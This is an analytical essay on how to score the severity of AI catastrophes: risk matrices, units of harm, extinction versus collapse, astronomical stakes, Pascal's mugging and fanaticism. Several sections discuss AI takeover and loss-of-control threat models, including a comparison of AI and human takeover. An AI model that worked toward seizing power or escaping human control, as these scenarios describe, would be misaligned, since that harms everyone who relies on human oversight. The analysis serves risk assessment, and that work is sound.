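### Why ranks from 1 to 5 are not enough

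The net risk score weighs one harm against another, so it requires severities on a *ratio scale*, which has a true zero and makes "ten times as bad" meaningful. Weight is measured on a ratio scale, so a 10-kilogram parcel is twice as heavy as a 5-kilogram one, in pounds as well as in kilograms. Finishing positions in a race form an *ordinal scale*, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so finishing fourth does not mean taking twice as long as finishing second.

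Utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem have no true zero, like temperatures in Celsius, but ratios of their differences are still meaningful, just as a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10. The severity of a catastrophe is the difference in utility between the world without it and the world with it. Severity is therefore zero when there is no catastrophe, and one catastrophe can be twice as severe as another.

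Many organisations use ranks anyway. A *risk matrix* is a table with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on such a matrix. Some users also multiply the ranks. The publisher Wolters Kluwer gives an example from the UK aviation regulator's guidance, where a "remote" event with "hazardous" results gets twice the score of an "improbable" event with "major" ones, which implies that it is twice as risky.

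*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than a tenth. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating. If the more likely hazards tend to be less severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

Suppose a risk matrix rates a probability above 10 per cent as high and a death toll above 100 million as high. A 9 per cent chance of 90 million deaths is low on both measures, so it gets the lowest priority, although its expected death toll is 8.1 million. A 1 per cent chance of 200 million deaths and a 12 per cent chance of 10 million deaths are each high on one measure, so both get a higher priority, although their expected death tolls are only 2 million and 1.2 million. The deadlier threats in this example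 are less likely, and AI threat models may well follow the same pattern, since extinction is presumably less likely than a smaller disaster.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the ranks in risk matrices with ratio scales and probability distributions. A matrix may still help a committee sort a long list of threats quickly, but the committee cannot use the ranks in a weighted sum.

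### The rubric in the Delphi study

The 2026 Delphi study defined its five levels of harm in ten areas, from deaths and financial loss to privacy and democratic norms. Its top level, which begins at a million deaths, also includes an existential threat to humanity and "authoritarian lock-in", so all three catastrophes in the worked example rank 5. If an evaluator used that rank as the severity, the sum would be

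(0.3 × −0.02 × 5) + (0.9 × 0.005 × 5) + (0.5 × 0.01 × 5) = +0.0175.

The training method now appears to make the world more dangerous, because a misuse catastrophe that kills 50 million people counts as much as extinction.

The levels also imply inconsistent dollar values for a life. Level 3 pairs 1 to 99 deaths with losses of $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per death. The bottom of level 5 pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. At the illustrative $10 million per life used earlier for cybercrime, $100 billion is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths.

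Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, a hundredfold difference within a single level. After testing the rubric with six experts, they raised the financial threshold for the top level from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. That left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. They think that a proper scale would require a separate Delphi study, but that they needed some rubric to compare 24 risks at all.

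The probabilities that experts gave to each severity level are more informative than the mean. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have a mean severity of 3.49, but the experts gave them a 21.5 and a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, respectively. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from level 5 to level 4 lowers the mean by 0.1, the same as moving them from level 2 to level 1, though the second change may only mean fewer serious injuries.

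### How far a ranking can go

Rankings can still help in choosing between policies. During the Cold War, people argued over whether it was better to be "red or dead", and McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, recast the question as a comparison of probabilities. He argued that if the United States gave up its nuclear weapons, nuclear war would become less likely and Soviet domination more likely. On his principle, a policy is better if it reduces the probability of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the probability of a significantly less bad one. This holds provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and the policy has no other bad effects large enough to outweigh the benefit.

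The philosopher Gregory Kavka had proposed instead that people who can rank disasters and their probabilities, but cannot measure either, should minimise the chance that any disaster happens. Kavka thought this rule favoured keeping the weapons, but McMahan replied that nobody knew which policy made disaster less likely overall.

In the worked example, the training method lowers the probability of an AI takeover by 0.6 percentage points, but raises the probability of a seizure of power by 0.5 points and of a misuse catastrophe by 0.45 points. If the three never occur together, the chance of some disaster rises by 0.35 points, so Kavka's rule counts against the method. McMahan's principle might favour it, but applying its word "significantly" already requires a rough idea of ratios of severity. A rough idea is enough here, because if a seizure of power is no worse than extinction, the method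 reduces expected harm as long as the misuse catastrophe is less than about 22 per cent as bad as extinction.

### Choosing a unit

Deaths are the easiest unit to count, and they suit epidemics well. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future while people go on living, perhaps in prosperity. That outcome has zero severity when measured in deaths. An evaluator who accepted this would drop the seizure of power from the worked example, and the total would fall to −47.775 million.

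Measuring harm in money makes it possible to compare cybercrime with damage to power grids. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, plots 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, using economic impact as a proxy for severity. The plot's two axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, so a score of 80 need not be twice as bad as 40. The report leaves out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. Money would also measure disempowerment badly, because a seizure of power would count as a benefit if the dictatorship's economy grew faster than that of the democracy it replaced.

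A third option is to count both the people who die and the future people who would never be born. This makes extinction far worse than 8 billion deaths, and on some estimates astronomically worse. This measure still gives a dictatorship a severity of zero if as many people live under it as would have lived otherwise.

Finally, an evaluator could estimate what share of the future's value each catastrophe would destroy. This fits *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which defines existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential. The review includes extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI and an unremovable totalitarian regime in this category. These outcomes may not be equally bad, so the evaluator still has to decide how much of that potential each would destroy.

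The table compares three of these units using invented assumptions. These are that 100 billion people would be born if there were no catastrophe, that 5 billion of those births would be lost during the recovery from a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, and that a dictatorship would make every life half as valuable.

| Unit | Everyone dies | 99% die and the survivors recover | Permanent dictatorship that kills nobody |
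|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 8 billion | 7.92 billion | 0 |
| Deaths plus lives that never begin | 108 billion | 12.92 billion | 0 |
| Share of value lost | 100% | 12% | 50% |

The share of value is the only one of the three units that counts the harm of the dictatorship, but it relies on a figure of one half that no one can measure. It also makes present deaths look small, since the 50 million deaths in the misuse entry would be less than 0.05 per cent of the total. Many people would consider this a reason to reject the unit.

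### Extinction against the death of 99 per cent

Measured by deaths, extinction is only 1 per cent worse than a catastrophe that spares 80 million people. If future lives also count, extinction is more than eight times as bad by the table's figures. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that going from 99 per cent of people killed to 100 per cent was much worse than going from peace to 99 per cent. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) describes a similar view as common among researchers who study these threats.

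Most people seem to disagree with Parfit about how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. Schubert and two colleagues gave 1,251 members of the British public several versions of his thought experiment. In the first, which compared no catastrophe, one that killed 80 per cent of the world's population and one that killed everyone, most participants ranked extinction as the worst outcome. But the British Psychological Society reports that fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent. A government that wants its severity scores to reflect public values would have to take this result into account, though it does not show who is right.

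Parfit's ranking depends on the premise that it is bad if a long and valuable future never happens. Some who accept this premise care about the number of happy lives, while others care about what people might still achieve in science, art and the struggle for justice.

Those who reject the premise object that the loss would harm no one. As McMahan puts it, nothing can be worse for people who never exist. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) discusses a third child whom a parent could have had but did not. If that child's absence is not a loss to anyone, it is hard to see why the absence of billions would be. According to the paper, antinatalists go further and hold that choosing extinction over survival can be obligatory, even if future people would have been happy. One can accept the objection without accepting the antinatalist view, because extinction would still kill everyone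 alive.

The disagreement can change the verdict on the training method. Suppose an evaluator uses the table's assumptions and values the dictatorship at half of 108 billion lives. The total is about −378 million if an AI takeover kills everyone, but about +193 million if it kills 99 per cent and the survivors recover. An evaluator who counts only deaths would rate those two takeovers as almost equally severe.

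Extinction also needs a probability separate from that of a global disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that showing how AI could cause a global disaster does not show that it could cause extinction, because people live in many places and some could adapt. An evaluator who counts every AI takeover as 8 billion deaths assumes that no takeover would leave survivors.

### Collapse with and without recovery

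Suppose a collapse of civilisation kills D people, there is a probability r that the survivors' descendants eventually recover, and a failure to recover loses a further amount L. The expected severity is

D + (1 − r) × L.

If a catastrophe kills 4 billion people and L is 100 billion lives, its severity is 14 billion with a 90 per cent chance of recovery and 54 billion with a 50 per cent chance. Food stores and surviving libraries could therefore matter more than a large reduction in the death toll, because they make recovery more likely.

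An evaluator who gives no weight to lives that never begin would set L much lower, but not necessarily at zero, because the survivors' children would exist and would live in worse conditions for longer. The dispute is mainly about the people who would never exist because of the collapse.

Stix and colleagues measure *persistence*, how hard it is to interrupt the course of harm, on a separate axis from severity. Keeping the axes separate avoids the need to choose an L, but anyone who wants a single score has to choose one. No one can observe that a loss is permanent, since survivors might recover after a thousand years. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, recovery does not require restoring today's institutions or technologies, as long as people keep or regain the capacity for a viable future.

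### AI takeover against human dictatorship

The misalignment entry assumed that an AI takeover kills everyone. If a takeover leaves people alive but powerless, it resembles the dictatorship in the structural entry, and their relative severity depends on whether the AI or the dictator would be the worse ruler.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, by Tom Davidson, leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI systems to behave well and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members. People willing to seize the world may also be unusually callous, vengeful or sadistic. Davidson also expects an AI system capable of a takeover to be extremely intelligent, and therefore less likely to make disastrous mistakes once in charge.

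He also gives reasons why AI takeover might be worse. An AI takeover would be evidence that alignment had failed, and the values of future AI systems are harder to predict than those of people, so the systems that seized power might have values far worse than average. Developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and an AI with those drives might fill the future with things people consider worthless. A human dictator who was secure and had plenty of resources would have less reason to mistreat anyone. In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader recalled that several people had previously concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

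Davidson's ranking assumes that a takeover's severity depends on how the ruler would use the future. People who value self-government in itself may regard both takeovers as equally bad, since either would end it permanently. If both have a severity of 4 billion, the training method's score is −3.775 million, but raising the human dictatorship's severity to 5 billion changes the score to +1.225 million.

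Davidson also distinguishes training an AI system to accept human control from training it to have good values. This distinction reveals a flaw in the formula, which treats severity as fixed even though the choice of training could change it. Suppose training for exact obedience cuts the chance of takeover from 10 to 8 per cent but leaves less room for training in ethics, which raises the severity of any takeover that still happens from 4 billion to 5 billion. The expected harm is then 0.10 × 4 billion without the method and 0.08 × 5 billion with it. Both equal 400 million, so the misalignment entry is zero.

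### The break-even severity

With extinction at 8 billion deaths, the score in the worked example depends on the severity of a permanent seizure of power as follows.

| Severity of a permanent seizure of power (death-equivalents) | Its contribution | Net risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +5 million | −42.8 million |
| 8 billion | +40 million | −7.8 million |
| 9.56 billion | +47.8 million | 0 |
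| 10 billion | +50 million | +2.2 million |

The other two entries add up to −47.775 million. Each death-equivalent assigned to a seizure of power adds 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005, to the score. The break-even severity is therefore 47.775 million / 0.005, or about 9.56 billion death-equivalents.

At the break-even point, dictatorship is about 19 per cent worse than the death of everyone alive. The ratio matters more than the exact number of death-equivalents, because the break-even point is 1.2X − 45 million, where X is the severity of extinction. An evaluator who counts extinction as the loss of 108 billion lives would reject the method only if dictatorship were worse than losing about 130 billion. If severity is measured as a share of the future's value, dictatorship would have to destroy about 120 per cent of that value, which means that life under dictatorship would be worse than no future at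 all.

McMahan's arguments suggest that most dictatorships would fall short of this. He thought that most people in the West would find life under Soviet domination worth living, as most people already living under it did. He also noted that people who preferred death could still choose it under Soviet domination, whereas nuclear war would kill people who wanted to live. He considered it far more important that future generations exist than that they be free of Soviet rule.

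These arguments are weaker against a regime that uses AI to watch everyone, since it might prevent suicide and escape. Someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters more than creating happy lives could reasonably consider a permanent and cruel dictatorship worse than extinction. So might someone who counts future people's suffering but not their happiness. Both could reject the training method without disputing any of the probabilities.

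Cox advises anyone who uses risk matrices to explain the judgments embedded in them, and evaluators should do the same for a net risk score. They should report the unit, the severity assigned to each catastrophe and the ethical premise behind it, including whether people who are never born count. They should also give the break-even severity and the verdict for people who reject the premise. For the training method, "it reduces expected harm unless a permanent seizure of power is about 1.2 times as bad as extinction" is more useful than "−7.775 million". The statement must also include the assumed credences and effects, because the break-even severity depends on them. At a credence of 0.6 in a seizure of power, for example, the break-even severity falls to 7.96 billion, slightly below the severity of extinction.

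## How extinction-level stakes come to decide the sum

In the worked example, extinction counted as 8 billion deaths. An evaluator who also counts the people who would never be born needs a much larger number. If humanity survives for another billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century, 10^17 people will live over those ten million centuries.

With that much at stake, hardly any credence in misalignment is too low to outweigh the misuse entry. Leave the seizure of power aside for a moment. The training method's 2-point effect on the chance of an AI takeover exactly offsets its 225,000 expected deaths from misuse when

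credence × 0.02 × 10^17 = 225,000,

so the break-even credence is about 1.1 × 10^−10, or one in nine billion. With 8 billion deaths at stake it would be about one in 700. Making misuse more likely hardly changes the verdict. Even if the method took a misuse catastrophe from impossible to certain wherever that threat model is correct, a credence of one in 44 million in misalignment would be enough to approve it.

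### Bostrom's argument from future lives

The best-known argument from such figures is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The paper assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering the probability of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would therefore save 100 million expected lives.

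Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out other planets and minds that run on computers. Including them, he arrived at 10^52 lives. If that figure has a 1 per cent chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^−20, has an expected gain of 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20, or 10^30 lives. Bostrom printed 10^20 instead, and a reader tried to reproduce his calculation in *help me understand this expected value calculation*. The error, a factor of ten billion, doesn't change his conclusion, because both numbers are far larger than the population of the Earth.

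He derived from these figures a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and acknowledged other moral ends.

An evaluator who followed maxipok would ignore the 50 million deaths in the misuse entry but might still count misuse as a risk. If a misuse catastrophe had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction, that chance alone would add 450 billion expected deaths to the entry, two million times the original 225,000. When the stakes are this large, it is important to know whether a lesser disaster could become an existential one.

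### When two dangers threaten the same future

Bostrom's existential catastrophes include more than extinction. Humanity could stagnate permanently, or reach its full technological powers in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". He thinks such outcomes are of comparable seriousness because they too could destroy most of the future's value. If a permanent seizure of power is one of them, the large number multiplies two entries in the worked example. Writing V for the lives at stake, the score is

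(0.3 × −0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01) × V + 225,000 = (−0.006 + 0.005) × V + 225,000.

The table shows the result for three values of V and three credences in the seizure of power.

| Lives at stake | Credence 0.5 | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | −7.775 million | +225,000 | +8.225 million |
| 10^17 | −10^14 | +225,000 | +10^14 |
| 10^52 | −10^49 | +225,000 | +10^49 |

Raising the stakes never changes the sign of the sum here, but raising the credence from 0.5 to 0.6 changes it at every level of stakes. At exactly 0.6, the two existential entries cancel, so misuse determines the sign. With 10^17 lives at stake, however, misuse can reverse the sign only if the two existential effects match to within about two parts in a trillion.

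So astronomical stakes make an existential threat outweigh lesser harms, but they do not settle a conflict between two existential threats. A credence of one in nine billion in misalignment was enough to outweigh misuse. To outweigh the seizure of power as well, the evaluator still needs a credence of about 25 per cent, the same as when 8 billion lives were at stake.

The conflict is this close only if the seizure of power is permanent. If the regime fell after a thousand years, the loss would be at most 10^11 lives. The regime's entry in the sum would then be 500 million, compared with 600 trillion for the AI takeover, and the evaluator could safely ignore it, as with misuse.

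### Pascal's mugging

Critics compare arguments from astronomical stakes to *Pascal's mugging*, a story retold and continued in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022). A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is 1 in 10^16, so the mugger promises him 10^18 days of happy life in return. The expected gain is 100 days, and Pascal values his wallet at one day, so he hands it over. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger would have promised more days.

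Bostrom's larger figure invites comparison with Pascal's case. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reads the argument as implying that people should give up enormous present benefits even for a chance of success of around 10^−30. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should accept such gambles. But people who worry about AI can also reply that their case is different.

### A small probability or a small change

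Part of the difference is whether the small number comes from a project's effect or from the credence in its threat model. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two safety projects. The first addresses a threat model with a credence of 10 per cent, but the project is so small that it would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 10^−8 if the model is correct. The second would lower that chance by 10 percentage points if its threat model is correct, but that model has a credence of only 10^−8. Multiplying credence by effect gives 10^−9 for both, so with 10^17 lives at stake, each project is worth 100 million expected lives.

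Suppose ten million people each fund one of the small projects, and the benefits add up. Together the projects lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if their threat model is correct, or by one point overall. The projects against the far-fetched danger all depend on the same doubtful claim, so the chance that any of them helps stays below one in a hundred million, however many people fund them.

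Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, draws the line in much the same place. One more dollar can raise a large project's chance of success only slightly, and he doesn't think that makes the project Pascalian. He would call it Pascalian if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to end the discussion.

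MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves compare work on existential risk to wearing a seat belt. Driving 500 miles carries roughly a one in a million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to buckle up. Greaves and MacAskill think a billion dollars of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI.

The training method has a 0.6 per cent chance of preventing a takeover, which makes it even less like Pascal's mugging. The charge of Pascalian reasoning applies to someone who thinks misalignment is almost impossible but supports the method anyway because 10^17 lives are at stake.

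### Is the danger improbable?

Yudkowsky rejects "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He thinks several coming technologies, including AI, have a substantial chance of deciding humanity's future, so anyone inclined to focus on a very unlikely danger should be able to find a more likely one with equal stakes. If he is right, the case for caution about AI needs only ordinary probabilities. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction is far higher than the minuscule probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

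A credence as low as one in nine billion is also hard to justify. Bostrom points out that when an analysis assigns a disaster a minute probability, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be much larger. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a trillion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is badly wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million.

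But how much a catastrophe would destroy is a separate question from how probable it is. The figure of 10^17 lives assumes that humanity, once past the dangers of AI, will survive for millions of centuries. Defenders of such figures often rely on the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that this hypothesis need not be likely, because even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. In the example, a 1 per cent chance of 10^17 lives equals 10^15 lives in expectation, so the break-even credence rises only from one in nine billion to one in 89 million.

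Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in his blog post *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), and objects that its users assign a probability where they ought to give an argument. Anyone can invent a scenario with vast stakes, such as his "time of carols" hypothesis, in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would put its probability below 10^−100. Most strong claims about the far future must have very low probabilities because they exclude one another, and at most 100 incompatible scenarios can each have a 1 per cent chance.

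He also breaks the time of perils hypothesis into four conditions. Risk must be high today, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century. It must fall within a few centuries, it must fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it must then stay low for a million or a billion years. If each condition had a probability of one in ten, given the ones before it, the hypothesis would have a probability of one in 10,000.

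The expected stakes shrink with each doubtful assumption they depend on. Granting a dozen such assumptions a 1 per cent chance each, given the ones before, multiplies the stakes by 10^−24. That reduces 10^17 lives to far less than one, but still leaves 10^28 of Bostrom's 10^52.

In a comment on the post, Yetter-Chappell replied that his numbers were illustrations. He objected that Thorstad had called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", as if that were enough to dismiss it. He had also made an exception for cases in which an equally credible opposite scenario cancels the first, and he finds endless carols much less credible than a time of perils. He is right that an unproven hypothesis still counts in an expected value. But the rules of expected value don't determine whether to give it a probability of 1 per cent or 10^−15, and Thorstad's demand for evidence seems fair when choosing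 that probability.

### Are the stakes overstated?

In his earlier paper on the mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad argues that estimates of the stakes are usually far too high. Bostrom's reduction of 10^−8 applies to the risk over the whole billion years, which makes it much larger than it sounds. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long. Many of the people most concerned about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this century. Bostrom's reduction would therefore require making each century about 100,000 times safer, and people today have little control over dangers a million years from now.

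If the risk instead stays at 20 per cent per century, a humanity that survives this century can expect to last five centuries (1 / 0.2), counting this one. At 10 billion lives a century, surviving AI is then worth 50 billion lives instead of 10^17. The break-even credence in misalignment rises from one in nine billion to about one in 4,400.

This model also limits what any safety work can achieve in one century. Removing the entire 20 per cent risk for this century gains 0.2 × 5, or one century's worth of lives, and removing a 1 per cent risk gains the same amount (0.01 × 100). When each century is better than the last by a fixed amount v, the limit is v / r, where r is the risk per century. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre gives this formula and, for a 20 per cent risk, a limit of five times the value of a single century. At 1 per cent, the limit would be a hundred times that value.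 As Harris explains in *Summary*, this is why Thorstad finds a stronger case for reducing existential risk when the risk is lower.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) answers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that these corrections remove only a few orders of magnitude. A 10 per cent chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, combined with a 10 per cent chance that nothing else destroys it on the way, would make preventing a catastrophe only 100 times less valuable. Thorstad also points out that on standard demographic models the population may well fall below a billion. Bentham's Bulldog replies that assuming just a 1 per cent chance of a civilisation that tries to create as many people as possible lowers the value by only two more orders of magnitude. Even a short-lived spacefaring civilisation might create enormous value each year.

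This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that today's level of risk must last forever. But its probabilities are as unsupported as the ones Thorstad complains about, and much of its force comes from starting at 10^52. Bentham's Bulldog considers even that an extreme underestimate, since someone might discover how to create vastly or infinitely more happy minds. An advocate who can answer every new discount with a larger future is in much the same position as the mugger. One commenter on the essay noted that in ordinary life, the larger a promised reward, the less of it people can expect to receive.

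Infinite stakes would not help the evaluator anyway, because one existential entry would be negative infinity and the other positive infinity, and their sum would be undefined. Tarsney lists this among the known failures of expected value, since an option with some chance of both an infinite gain and an infinite loss cannot be compared with anything else.

For finite stakes, Thorstad's corrections matter most at tiny credences. At a credence of 0.3 and 50 billion lives, the misalignment entry is still −300 million, more than a thousand times the misuse entry. If misalignment and a seizure of power would forfeit the same future, the corrections shrink both entries by the same factor, so they don't settle the conflict between the two.

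### Shrinking noisy estimates

If one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75, most people would trust the second rating more. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how a beer-rating site handles this problem. The site in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. The same adjustment would lower the first restaurant to 3.97 stars and the second only to 4.70.

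Karnofsky recommends treating estimates of how much good an action does in the same spirit. An evaluator starts with a *prior*, a view of how valuable such actions usually are, and moves from it towards the new estimate only as far as the estimate is reliable. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, the result is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Take a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is

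X / (X² + 1).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 100 becomes about 0.01. On this model, a mugger should get less as his promise grows, because doubt about the promise grows faster than the promise itself.

Choosing among many estimates makes the problem worse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* draws on work by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2. If a company tested 30 useless training methods, with a standard error of one percentage point in each test, the best of them would on average seem to cut the chance of takeover by about 2 points, the same effect as in the worked example.

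*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* accepts that noisy estimates need some correction but disputes how much. Karnofsky's bell-shaped prior makes a value ten standard deviations above average about 10^22 times less likely than an average one, so it all but rules out exceptional projects in advance. Yet some seem to exist. According to the essay, astronomers spent roughly $100 million on ruling out an imminent asteroid impact of the size that killed the dinosaurs. Such impacts happen about once in 100 million years, so the money bought protection against a one in a million risk of extinction per century, at about $10,000 per existing life saved, before counting future lives. An estimate could also be corrected twice if whoever made it had already lowered it for seeming too good to be true.

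A correction that defeats the mugger under one prior can leave an estimate astronomical under another. Suppose an evaluator expects a typical project to save one life, give or take a factor of 1,000, and a new estimate for one project is 10^12 lives, with the same uncertainty. If both uncertainties form bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the adjusted median is 10^6, a million times lower than the new estimate. But the adjusted mean is about 1.5 × 10^11, only seven times lower, because it includes a small chance that the project saves vastly more lives.

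Russell also finds an odd result when Pascal plans ahead for his own errors. Pascal should discount the muggers he judges unusually honest, since he has probably overestimated their honesty. By the same reasoning, he should raise his estimate for those he judges unusually dishonest, and he may end up paying them. The discount in Russell's model is also always finite, so a large enough offer can still outweigh it.

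For the training method, shrinkage matters more when weighing the two existential threats against each other than when weighing them against misuse. Suppose a typical method has no effect on either danger, give or take one percentage point. If the estimates of −2 points for takeover and +1 point for seizure of power each have a standard error of one point, both shrink by half. Their balance becomes −0.003 + 0.0025, and the method still reduces risk. But the takeover estimate may well be less reliable, since nobody has observed an AI takeover, while people have seized power many times in history. If its standard error is two points, it shrinks to −0.4 points, the balance becomes −0.0012 + 0.0025, and the method increases risk. This holds whether 8 billion or 10^17 lives are at stake.

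## The fanaticism objection and the arguments on both sides

When 10^17 lives were at stake, a credence of one in nine billion in misalignment was enough to outweigh 225,000 expected deaths from misuse. Many people would reject any method that gives so much weight to such a small probability. Philosophers call accepting such a method *fanaticism*, and some defend it.

### Positive and negative fanaticism

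*Positive fanaticism* is the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some greater finite good so valuable that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the smaller good for certain. *Negative fanaticism* is the view that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some greater finite loss so bad that accepting the smaller loss for certain is better than running that risk of the greater one.

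*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives an everyday example of a small risk that justifies a sacrifice. A woman with a slight cough, almost certainly from an allergy, stays away from her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there and she might have COVID-19. She disappoints her mother, probably for nothing, but most people would think she chose well. A negative fanatic thinks the same reasoning holds however small the chance, provided the possible loss is large enough.

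The negative form matters more here because the net risk score counts harms. A government that bans a useful AI system accepts a sure loss to avoid a possible catastrophe. Suppose it assigns a probability of only 10^−30 to some threat model, and the ban would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point if that model is correct. Even if the ban caused 50 million deaths, the score would favour the ban once the catastrophe was worse than 5 × 10^39 deaths. Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future lives is far above that. Since the score multiplies by severity without a ceiling, it is fanatical in both forms.

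Many people find the negative form easier to accept. It may seem negligent to ignore a tiny chance of endless suffering to avoid a small sacrifice, even though it seems prudent to turn down a tiny chance of paradise.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. He then offers a hundred years at a very slightly lower chance, and keeps making offers of this kind.

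| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 50% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth. Yet someone who accepts all 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life for a minuscule chance of a far longer life, and will almost certainly die that night.

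Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if, for any certain payoff and any probability above zero, it ranks some large enough payoff at that probability above the certain one. This is nearly the same as positive fanaticism. They call a theory *timid* if a slight fall in the probability of a payoff sometimes outweighs any increase in its size. More exactly, however strictly one defines "slight", there are a payoff and two slightly different probabilities such that the payoff at the higher probability is at least as good as any payoff at the lower one.

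A theory that is not timid must be reckless, unless it gives up transitivity. On such a theory, a larger payoff can always compensate for a cut in probability of some fixed percentage, say 0.1 per cent. Suppose we start with any guaranteed payoff and repeatedly cut its probability by 0.1 per cent, each time raising the payoff enough to make the new prospect better than the previous one. After 13,809 cuts, the probability is below one in a million, yet by transitivity the last prospect is better than the first. Further cuts can bring the probability below any level above zero, so the theory is reckless.

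The argument also works for losses. A person starts with a chance of less than one in 10^21 of suffering for 10^50,000 years. Each trade divides the length of the suffering by ten but makes it very slightly more likely, so every trade seems worth accepting. After 50,000 trades, the person is certain to suffer for a year.

Beckstead and Thomas find all three options unpalatable. They don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think their argument is a fair reason to take that option more seriously.

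Timidity has odd results for modest prizes, though it may sound sensible when the prize is already enormous. A theory that is timid about saving lives might rank a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people at least as high as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers a new version of the machine that saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions, and the pattern continues. Each version seems clearly better than the last. The thousandth saves 10^1003 people, or nobody if it malfunctions, so the raffle now offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003. The timid theory implies that this is no better than the raffle with the original machine.

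### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Suppose a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first would buy bednets that prevent one death from malaria. The second would study how to run minds on an exotic form of matter, with a tiny chance of eventually creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that the research is the better choice, however small its chance of success.

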